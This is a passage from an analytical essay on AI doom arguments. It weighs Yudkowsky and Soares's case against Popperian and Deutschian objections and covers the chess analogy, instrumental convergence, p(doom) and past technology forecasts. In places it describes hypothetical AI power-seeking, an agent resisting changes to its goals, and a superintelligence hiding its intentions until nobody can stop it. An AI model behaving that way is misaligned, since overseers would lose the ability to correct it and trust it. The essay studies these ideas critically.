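Yudkowsky's best-known answer, in *Belief in Intelligence*, uses chess. He asks what he means when he says that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. He means that Kasparov will win the game. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will get there, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough, and knows the roads.

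He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the same idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. You can't predict its moves unless you play as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They think that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

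This is a good but limited answer to Popper. His argument works against forecasts that depend on the content of a future discovery, but you can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing what moves it will find. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when a stronger player surprises you, you learn something new about chess. So you can predict the result of a game even when much of the play is new to you.

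In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictions that are "easy calls" from those that are "hard calls". Quirk quotes two of their examples of easy calls in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will melt. Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but your ticket won't win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and a hard call how it would do so.

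But the ice cube and the chess game are predictable for different reasons. The ice melts without anything steering its molecules, because nearly every way they could move leads to melted ice. If chess pieces moved at random, Stockfish would win no more often than you would. It wins because it steers toward a win, and we can predict this because we know its goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Kasparov. Yet he and Soares also believe that nobody can reliably predict or choose the goals of a superintelligence built with present methods, so they can expect it to achieve its goals without knowing what outcome that would be.

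A follower of Deutsch could add that predicting a chess result means applying an explanation people already have. We know the rules, we know roughly how Stockfish chooses its moves, and it has played an enormous number of games. The rating system uses past results to forecast new ones, so a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91% of the available points, counting a draw as half. We have no such record of a superintelligence competing with humanity.

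### Outside the chessboard

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* gives other reasons why chess is a poor model. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Both also start with the same pieces, so a small difference in skill can be decisive. An AI trying to take over the world would start with far less than governments and large companies. Even in chess, the result would be much harder to predict if Stockfish had to start without its queen. The article also notes that a person can easily match a chess program by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. It suggests that people could likewise ask other AI systems to help them against a hostile one.

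*Understanding AI* also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted that evolution would produce the peacock's tail. But their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. If some systems are too complicated for any amount of cleverness to predict, a superintelligence would have to do experiments too, which are slow and often fail. Popper's argument implies a similar limit in politics and war. A superintelligence would be part of the society it was trying to predict, so it couldn't foresee everything that people might think of to stop it.

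A superintelligence would only have to predict events better than its opponents to win. The absence of fixed rules could also help the stronger side, since even a weak chess player knows which moves are possible. Quirk reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that humans didn't think was possible, and that they compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. Smallpox and thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs, but people can lose to weapons they have never imagined. Help from other AI systems would be useful only if people could trust them, and if alignment is hard, those systems may have the same faults.

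Deutsch has another reason to doubt that a machine could outclass us as Stockfish does. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense", because he holds that people are already universal explainers. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed in the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). He replied that if this reasoning showed that robots couldn't wipe out humanity, it would also show that Häggström himself, as a universal explainer, couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

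The commenter he was arguing with objected that Deutsch never said universality makes extinction impossible. That seems right, but "in every important sense" is still too strong. Being able in principle to understand your opponent's plan helps little if you understand it a year too late. The commenter had earlier quoted a critic who thought that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem. The critic meant this to be reassuring, but a thousand capable people who all want the same thing can do a lot of damage.

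The chess example shows that one can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would beat humanity from a poor starting position, and no evidence that it would want to.

### Do most goals lead to power?

Yudkowsky and Soares think they don't need to know the driver's destination because of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the book's website, points out that drivers are going to many different places but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. Bostrom (2012) limited the thesis to agents that are intelligent enough. Some things that would help with most goals are less obvious than money or survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. If someone changed it to want as few as possible, there would probably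 be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

The part of this explanation that says power is useful is good by Deutsch's standard, meaning that it is hard to vary. Power is roughly the ability to get what you want, whatever that is, so you can't easily change the explanation to make power useless. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a room where it can pick any of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the room is the better choice 75% of the time. Researchers have proved similar theorems about more complicated decisions, and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how they bear on the risk of catastrophe.

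The 75% figure assumes that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the system's favorite. But developers train the system, and training makes some goals much more likely than others, even if they aren't always the ones the developers intended. If a system ends up with the goal of bringing about the outcome behind the first door, the number of options behind the other door is irrelevant. Counting possible goals without asking which ones training tends to produce resembles the mistake Alexander found in counting possible aliens.

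The step from what is useful to an agent to what it will do is also easy to vary. Thorstad questioned this step with his remark about robbing a bank. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that an action would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will take it. The drivers illustrate the difference, since nearly all of them buy their fuel rather than seize the gas station. Whether an AI would buy or seize depends on its scruples, what it could get away with, and whether trade would be cheaper. You can change your assumptions about any of these without contradicting anything we know about minds.

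Another weakness is that the explanation can fit good behavior as well as bad. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. That is sensible to expect from a clever enemy, but it means a system that behaves well may be either harmless or waiting for its chance to act. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making a case that no evidence could refute.

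The accusation is only partly fair. If the theory is right, some less capable systems should begin to seek power when they are planning far ahead and power would help. Researchers can look for this, since these systems are less able to hide their behavior. If systems became much better at planning and never showed this tendency in well-designed tests, that would count against the theory, although it wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

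Instrumental convergence is a good explanation of why power-seeking is a danger. It would support a prediction that some AI systems will seek power if people build enough capable ones with enough different goals. Forecasting that practically any superintelligence would kill everyone also requires explaining what goals training produces, and people know much less about that.

### If anyone builds it

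The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional. They claim that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, not that everyone is certain to die. Popper didn't object to conditional predictions, and he thought some were especially useful. He distinguished *technological predictions*, which describe what people must do to get a certain result, from predictions of events that nobody can prevent, which he called prophecies. A typhoon warning is a prophecy in this sense, while a statement about how strong a shelter must be to survive the typhoon is a technological prediction. Deutsch uses the word "prophecy" differently.

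Popper also thought that laws of nature could be expressed as statements about what people can't do, such as that you can't carry water in a sieve. The book's main claim can take the same form: you can't build a superintelligence with present methods and survive. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity, the supposed point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, on the border between Popper's two categories. People would create the singularity through their own ingenuity, but it also involves permanent limits on what human reason can grasp.

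A conditional warning can help create the knowledge that makes the disaster avoidable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nobody could have said then exactly what would replace all these gases. But the warning gave governments a reason to restrict them and companies a reason to look for substitutes. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phaseout, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

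Somebody who told Molina and Rowland in 1974 that people would find a solution would have been right, but partly because other people took their warning about the ozone layer seriously. What scientists didn't yet know could also have made things worse. In 1985 they reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that the existing theory had not predicted, because it left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

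A follower of Popper can accept all of this and still reject the warning about AI. Molina and Rowland's forecast was convincing because other scientists could check the chemistry in a laboratory. Its conditional form added no support, since "If anyone builds it, everyone will be fine" has the same form. The critic can also ask what "present methods" covers. Deutsch thinks that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet. If he is right, and superintelligence requires it too, nobody will ever build superintelligence with present methods, and whoever has the idea may also see how to make the result safe.

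Yudkowsky and Soares answer the second point in a passage that Quirk quotes, where they say that engineers failed to craft AI but succeeded in growing it. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without needing to understand how it thinks. They might reach superintelligence in the same way and still have no idea how to control it. This is a strong answer because it gives a reason why developers could learn to build such a system without learning to align it. But it doesn't show that the goals of a grown system would be deadly.

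Relying on the conditional form has a further difficulty, because "Don't build it" is urgent only if somebody is likely to build it soon. In *The Problem*, published shortly before the book, MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This statement is cautious, but it isn't conditional, and it is about the growth of knowledge. A government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty would need some estimate like this, so Popper's argument still applies to the warning, at least in part.

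A warning that prevents a disaster also makes it harder to judge the people who gave it. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists the year 2000 computer problem, along with Malthus, among predictions of catastrophe that turned out to be wrong. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the programs, so the warning may have been right. Some countries that had prepared much less also had little trouble, which leaves the question open.

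Quirk makes a similar point about people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades. He thinks they were right about the danger and wrong only about humanity's ability to avoid it. But a forecaster could say this after almost any failure. The Guardian's reviewer recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. That didn't happen, and no great campaign against nanotechnology prevented it. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, we have to know how the disaster would have happened and what people did that stopped it. Scientists know both for ozone depletion because they measured the chlorine in the stratosphere.

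### The optimists' own forecasts

People who dismiss forecasts of AI doom often say that superintelligence is a long way off. Häggström (2017) argued that this claim needs as much support as the claim that it is near. He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who treats a favorite hypothesis as true until somebody conclusively proves the alternative. Popper did point out an asymmetry of this kind, in that one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. According to Häggström, his colleagues Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi treated superintelligence like the black swan, and assumed that people couldn't achieve it by 2100 unless someone proved otherwise by building it.

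Häggström then imagined someone who reverses the burden of proof. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, and that until somebody identifies it, we should assume people can build a superintelligence by 2100. Häggström thinks this argument is just as arbitrary. It is also close to Deutsch's view that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, though that view doesn't supply a date. Whether people will build a superintelligence this century depends on which ideas they have and when, so a consistent follower of Popper can't be confident of either answer without an explanation.

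Dubhashi remarked that he also ignored the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and destroying the world. Häggström replied that physicists had given strong arguments that this chance was small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. He had in mind a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued in part that cosmic rays have been striking very dense stars for billions of years, and that those stars would no longer exist if such collisions produced dangerous black holes. Deutsch should want this kind of reassurance, because it explains why the disaster won't happen.

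No comparable explanation supports the claim that people will solve alignment in time. Deutsch doesn't make that claim, since he concedes that solutions sometimes come too late. But he does say that only rapid growth of knowledge can save civilization, and that defenders will have the advantage if they don't hold themselves back. These expectations about what people will discover and how they will use it may be reasonable, but they depend on unknown knowledge in the same way as the opposite expectation, that attackers or misaligned systems will get ahead.

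Promises about how an AI system will behave have the same weakness. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't predict everything a more intelligent system will do, even if they know its goal. If you could predict all its decisions, you could make the same decisions yourself, so it wouldn't be more intelligent than you. The argument resembles Popper's proof about predictors and has a similar limit. A beginner can't predict Kasparov's moves, but she can predict that he won't move a rook diagonally. Developers might likewise guarantee that a system will never do some particular thing, but it is much harder to guarantee that it will behave well in situations nobody has thought of.

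Deutsch would probably agree that nobody can promise an AGI would be safe. He thinks that an AGI would be a person, and nobody can guarantee how a child will turn out. His view is consistent, but it means that a developer who wants to build an AGI can't cite the unpredictability of knowledge as an assurance of safety.

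## Whether probabilities can be put on what depends on unknown knowledge

A regulator who can't get a guarantee that an AGI would be safe might ask for the odds instead. People who forecast catastrophe often give them; Shapira's figure is 50%. Deutsch thinks such figures have no basis, but he accepts some other probabilities about the future, so the two sides disagree about what justifies giving a probability.

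### Asteroids and the one in six

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He added up the separate dangers and allowed for what people would do about them. Walker asked Deutsch whether estimates like this should help people decide which dangers to deal with first. Deutsch said "absolutely not", except where the probability comes from a good explanation. His example was the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will strike the earth within a thousand years, which astronomers can calculate. He thought much of Ord's book consisted of good arguments and proposals, which didn't need the numbers.

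Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe how scientists calculate the risk from asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any they have observed. Using data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. So a probability can have a good basis even if nobody has ever seen the event, though it helps in this case that new ideas don't change the paths of asteroids.

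Deutsch told Walker that nobody can estimate the chance of a strike by an object from farther away, such as from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies around the sun. That seems too strict, because the moon's craters record impacts by objects from everywhere. They limit how common such strikes can be, even if nobody knows where each object came from. A partial explanation can therefore support a rough probability, or at least an upper limit. Even a partial explanation of this kind is much harder to find for AI.

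### A number in somebody's head

Deutsch told Pinker that a p(doom) describes only somebody's brain, a remark that reflects a narrow view of probability. He agreed that expectations can be strong or weak, but thought putting a number on one was like being asked whether you are very sure and answering that you are. He told Walker that probability makes sense only for a physical process that really is random, such as the one that brings a particular patient to a particular doctor. If many of the doctor's neighbors have come from Brazil, it is meaningful to say that a patient is more likely to have Zika.

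But this would also rule out the asteroid figure. Whether an asteroid hits the earth in the next thousand years depends almost entirely on where the asteroids are now and how gravity moves them. Astronomers give a probability because they don't know all the orbits precisely enough, so their number also reflects the limits of somebody's knowledge.

A better reason for treating the two figures differently is that the astronomers' number doesn't depend much on who calculates it. Two astronomers with the same data and the same physics should get roughly the same answer, and if they don't, they can look for the mistake. Two people can read the same literature on AI and arrive at estimates of 1% and 90%, and neither can point to a step that the other got wrong.

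Pinker defended putting numbers on beliefs by pointing to betting. He had been following a market on whether Harvard's president would have to resign by the end of the year, and the price moved in response to events that made a resignation more or less likely. Deutsch replied that such markets are a way of making money from knowledge. He had once bought shares in Apple when everyone else expected it to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something they didn't. Both descriptions could be right, since a price can summarize what people know only if some of them know something.

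### The Popper–Miller theorem

Deutsch also rejects Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief takes the form of probabilities. He doesn't think theories have probabilities, and he adds that if they did, evidence would not support them in the way Bayesians suppose. For the second claim he relies on Popper and Miller's *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), which is so condensed that he and a colleague have spent several years trying to write a clearer account of the proof.

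For example, suppose somebody draws a card at random from ten cards numbered 1 to 10. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the card is a 2 or a 4, and let *e* be the evidence that it is even. If *h* is true, *e* must be true as well.

1. Before you learn anything, *h* has a probability of 0.2 and *e* has a probability of 0.5.
2. The statement "*h* or not *e*" is true if the card is 2, 4 or any odd number. That covers seven of the ten cards, so its probability is 0.7.
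3. You learn that the card is even. Five cards are left and two of them make *h* true, so *h* rises to 0.4.
4. The odd cards are now out, so only the 2 and the 4 make "*h* or not *e*" true. Its probability has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4.

Because *h* implies *e*, *h* is equivalent to the conjunction of *e* and "*h* or not *e*". Learning *e* raised the probability of *e* by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and lowered the probability of "*h* or not *e*" by 0.3. The difference, 0.2, is how much the probability of *h* rose. The fall always equals (1 − P(*e*)) × (1 − P(*h* given *e*)), here 0.5 × 0.6, so the probability of "*h* or not *e*" falls unless *e* was already certain or *e* makes *h* certain.

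According to *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, Popper and Miller held that "*h* or not *e*" is the part of the hypothesis *h* that goes beyond the evidence *e*, because it is just what you need to add to *e* to get *h*. If they are right, the evidence supports only the part of the hypothesis that it already implies, and counts against the rest. They concluded that probabilities can't justify induction, which is reasoning from what people have observed to what they haven't.

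Bayesians accept the arithmetic but deny that "*h* or not *e*" is the part of *h* that goes beyond the evidence. Five of the seven cards that made "*h* or not *e*" true were odd, so it was probable mainly because *e* might have been false. Learning that *e* is true therefore makes it less probable.

Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You take one at random and toss it twice. Before the first toss, the chance that the second will be heads is 50%. If the first is heads, that chance rises to 82%. Popper and Miller could split this prediction in the same way and credit the whole increase to the statement "at least one of the two tosses is heads", which must be true once the first toss is heads. But you have still learned something about a toss that hasn't happened yet, which seems to be all that induction was supposed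 to provide.

The Bayesians seem to be right in this argument, but that does little to help someone defend a p(doom). You could calculate the 82% only because you knew what kinds of coins were in the bag. Deutsch can give up the theorem and still ask what comparable knowledge the forecaster has about AI.

### Shapira's debate with two Popperians

In 2024 Shapira debated Bayesian epistemology for nearly three hours with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, the podcasters who had also discussed AGI with the Deep Dish blogger. He asked for their p(doom). Chugg said his number would change so much from day to day that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani refused to put numbers on his beliefs, but said he put AI doom in the same category as the Mayan apocalypse.

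Both objected to calling the strength of a belief a probability, because people then compare it with numbers that come from data. They had no objection to rating it on a scale of one to ten. Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten and the risk from volcanoes far lower. Scientists can estimate the danger from volcanoes by counting past eruptions, but Masrani thinks nothing comparable supports the AI figure, and that using the same word for both is misleading.

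Chugg's best argument was that a probability adds nothing to the reasons behind it. Suppose you think the chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years is one in ten, and an expert on international relations tells you it is one in 50. You would ask each other for reasons and end up discussing which countries have which weapons and what they stand to gain. Either of you might change your mind. Chugg saw no use in then putting a new number on the result, because the arguments alone would have caused any change.

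Shapira's best argument was to ask the other two whether they would stake $10 against his $1,000 on the coming American presidential election, choosing whichever candidate they liked. They said they would, although neither had a good explanation of who was going to win. Chugg agreed that if Shapira kept reducing the $1,000, he would eventually refuse the bet. The amount at which he would refuse measures his confidence more precisely than the words "too close to call". Chugg didn't mind people calling the result an expected value, provided they didn't confuse it with one that a statistician had worked out from data.

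Shapira is right that people who have to choose can't avoid comparing risks. A government that pays for defenses against asteroids but not against AI has compared them, even if nobody wrote down a figure. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes instead that we think of possible actions, criticize them, repeat this in rough proportion to the decision's importance, and choose the action that best survives. This is good advice for finding better options. But to judge how important a decision about some danger is, you have to consider how likely the danger is as well as how bad it would be, so the method still depends on something like a probability.

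The bet doesn't work for AI doom, though, because, as Shapira himself pointed out, nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A market therefore has no way to reward people who price it correctly. His argument shows that people have betting odds for elections, where they lose money if their odds are wrong, but it doesn't show that a p(doom) is reliable.

### Too unreliable for policy

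Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates for AI are too unreliable for governments to use, though they do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. In a liberal democracy, they say, a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them, and "an expert thinks it is 10% likely" is not a justification unless the expert can explain the 10%.

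They consider three ways of explaining such a probability. The first is to count past events, as car insurers do with accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, which would describe present technology rather than the technology people are worried about. The second is to combine counts with a physical theory, as astronomers do, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves the third, personal judgment, and people's judgments vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

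Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence that a forecaster can judge tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to an event with a one in a million chance. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that F is better.

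Asking only about rare events would make G's exaggeration much easier to detect. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 5 events in every 1,000 would happen, while G's forecasts would imply 10. A few thousand questions would be enough to reveal the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration undetectable. However, someone who passed the test by forecasting rare accidents or freak weather might still be very bad at forecasting AI.

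In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. That misses their point, since one can accept all of Bayesian epistemology and still think a particular number is a bad guess. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman replied more directly that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy.

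The fullest defense of probabilities for one-off events is Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Suppose engineers conclude that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" covers both. Alexander also describes a respected forecasting team that gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. An oil trader who relies on the team's numbers will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. If someone insists that the 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

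This is a strong reply to Deutsch's remark about brains, because the trader doesn't care where the number is as long as it helps. But the trader has good reason to trust the team, because events it calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters independently arrive at similar numbers. Estimates of AI doom have no such record, and good forecasters don't agree about them. Alexander gave 33% when he answered Cowen and 20% in this later essay, where he set a deadline of 2100. He may have had good reasons for the change, but readers can't check either figure against results.

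He admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered the experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

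They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. One reader reasonably asked in the comments how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. "Likely to increase" is also a judgment of probability, and leaving out the number doesn't make it better supported.

### Probabilities before proof

A mathematician who expects somebody to settle a conjecture within ten years faces a difficulty even if she is a convinced Bayesian. According to probability theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", logically implies every theorem. So if the conjecture is a theorem, she ought to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even though nobody has found the proof. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about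 logical consequences that a person hasn't yet worked out.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) showed how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. They imagine a stock market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the probability that the reasoner gives the statement, so 70 cents means 70%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard.

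For example, suppose there is no quick way to work out distant digits of pi. The algorithm then learns to give a probability of about 10% to the statement that a particular distant digit is a 7. If it kept charging only 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, a trader could buy one share in each of 100 such statements for $5, collect about $10 when somebody computed the digits, and do this repeatedly.

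The result refutes the strongest reading of Popper's claim that no rational method can predict the growth of knowledge. In a precise sense, a reasoner can give rational probabilities to statements before anyone has proved them, and can often recognize a pattern long before the proofs are found. The result doesn't conflict with MacIntyre's argument about the wheel, since the algorithm can give a theorem a high probability without knowing how it will be proved.

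But the mathematician can't use the theorem to decide whether to say 70% or 40% today. The algorithm's probabilities are guaranteed to be consistent with one another only in the limit, after endless time to think, and no general method can calculate how long they will take to become good. The algorithm would still meet the standard if you replaced its probabilities for the first million days with nonsense, because the standard concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

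The algorithm also works on statements in a fixed formal language, and a steady supply of proofs corrects its mistakes. Nobody knows how to write "people will learn to align superintelligence in time" in such a language, and there is no supply of similar settled cases. Logical induction removes one objection in principle to probabilities about future knowledge, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate p(doom).

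### At any cost

Deutsch complains that if you concede even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, you are committed to any precaution against it. This assumes that you count extinction as an infinite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs everything else. Putting the probability at zero doesn't solve the problem, because it means that no evidence could ever persuade you, which breaks the Bayesians' own rules.

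The "any cost" conclusion comes from treating the loss as infinite, not from the probability. Suppose instead that extinction means the loss of 8 billion lives, and that society should spend up to $10 million to save a life, which is close to what American regulators assume. A one in a million chance of extinction then amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and removing it would be worth $80 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of what the world produces in a year. A precaution that cost $1 trillion would cost far more than it was worth, and one that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth $8 billion.

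So Deutsch is wrong that conceding one in a million loses the argument. But if the chance is 1%, and many people put the chance for AI higher than that, the same calculation gives $800 trillion, which is several years of world output. Counting everyone who might ever be born would make even the one in a million figure enormous. With stakes this large, it matters a great deal whether the probability is reliable, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to act on a guess.

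Refusing to give a probability is no protection, because somebody who believes in infinite losses can make the same demand of a person who admits only that extinction is possible.

Even an infinite loss wouldn't justify every precaution, because some precautions are dangerous. Suppose that halting AI lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one in a million but also delays vaccines, raising the risk of extinction from engineered plagues by two in a million. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction should then oppose the halt. Deutsch believes that slowing the growth of knowledge does more harm than good in much this way. To decide whether he is right, a government would need to compare the risk with and without the precaution, and a single p(doom) doesn't provide either figure.

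### What would count as evidence

Whether humanity survives to 2100 will do little to show whose p(doom) was right. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If people survive, that will favor a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 50% by only about two to one, because the first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it a 50% chance.

Researchers could learn more from a large number of forecasts about discoveries, each with a deadline and a clear rule for deciding whether it came true. They might ask forecasters how likely each of 500 open problems is to be solved within ten years. If the forecasters are good, about one in five of the problems they rated at 20% should be solved by then. But if a fifth of all such problems are solved every decade, someone who says 20% for every problem will pass this test without knowing anything about any of them. The forecasts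 carry information only if the highly rated problems are solved more often than the others, and they are useful only if they predict better than a simple rule, such as counting how many people are working on each problem.

For AI, forecasters could be tested on the steps in the argument for catastrophe. Before a new model comes out, they could estimate how likely it is to seek unauthorized access during long tasks, or predict whether an alignment method that works on the current model will work on the new one. Hickman values numerical forecasts partly because they let others track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can measure skill at making them. If forecasters with a high p(doom) regularly did better on such questions than those with a low one, their view of the larger danger would deserve more weight,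 though they might still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

It would also be a good sign if forecasters who started far apart moved closer together as the results came in. If they saw the same results for years and still gave probabilities of 1% and 90%, Deutsch would have a good case that the numbers mostly reflected the forecasters themselves.

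## How well technology and AI have been forecast

Many forecasts about technology are now old enough to check. A forecast can be about what people will discover, when they will discover it, how fast a technology will improve, or what effects it will have. Forecasters have done much better on some of these questions than on others.

### Moonshine

Rutherford made his remark about moonshine at a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933, and he had good reason. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing charged particles at them. A hit released energy, but nearly every particle missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. On his walk, Szilard thought of a way around the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed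 one, each reaction could set off two more.

Szilard didn't know which element, if any, would do this. He patented the idea and spent years testing the wrong elements. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium. Early in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Within weeks, experiments showed that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. American scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's remark.

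Both sides in the dispute over AI can use the story. A follower of Popper can point out that the leading expert on the atom couldn't foresee an idea that somebody else was about to have. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns of AI catastrophe, uses it to argue against colleagues who say that superintelligence is too far off to worry about.

Rutherford's forecast also shows a weakness in Deutsch's test. Rutherford had a good explanation of why the known method would never produce useful energy, and he was right about that method. But a forecast that people will never do something needs an explanation that rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of. The law of conservation of energy does this for perpetual motion machines, but Rutherford had no comparable law to rule out atomic energy.

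Some features of atomic energy were predictable long before 1933. Physicists knew from radioactivity that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy, and H. G. Wells used this in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities. Szilard had read it. Wells's bombs keep exploding for days and are nothing like the real ones, but he was right that the energy was there and that somebody might find a way to release it. He couldn't have worked out how or when from the physics of 1914.

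### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), about 45% of the forecasts got an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold Albright used for accuracy.

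The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, cheap missile defense, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

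Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also made a separate list of 25 less likely innovations, and would have bet on these at odds between five to one against and five to one on. From these odds, Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the first 100 a chance of more than 83%.

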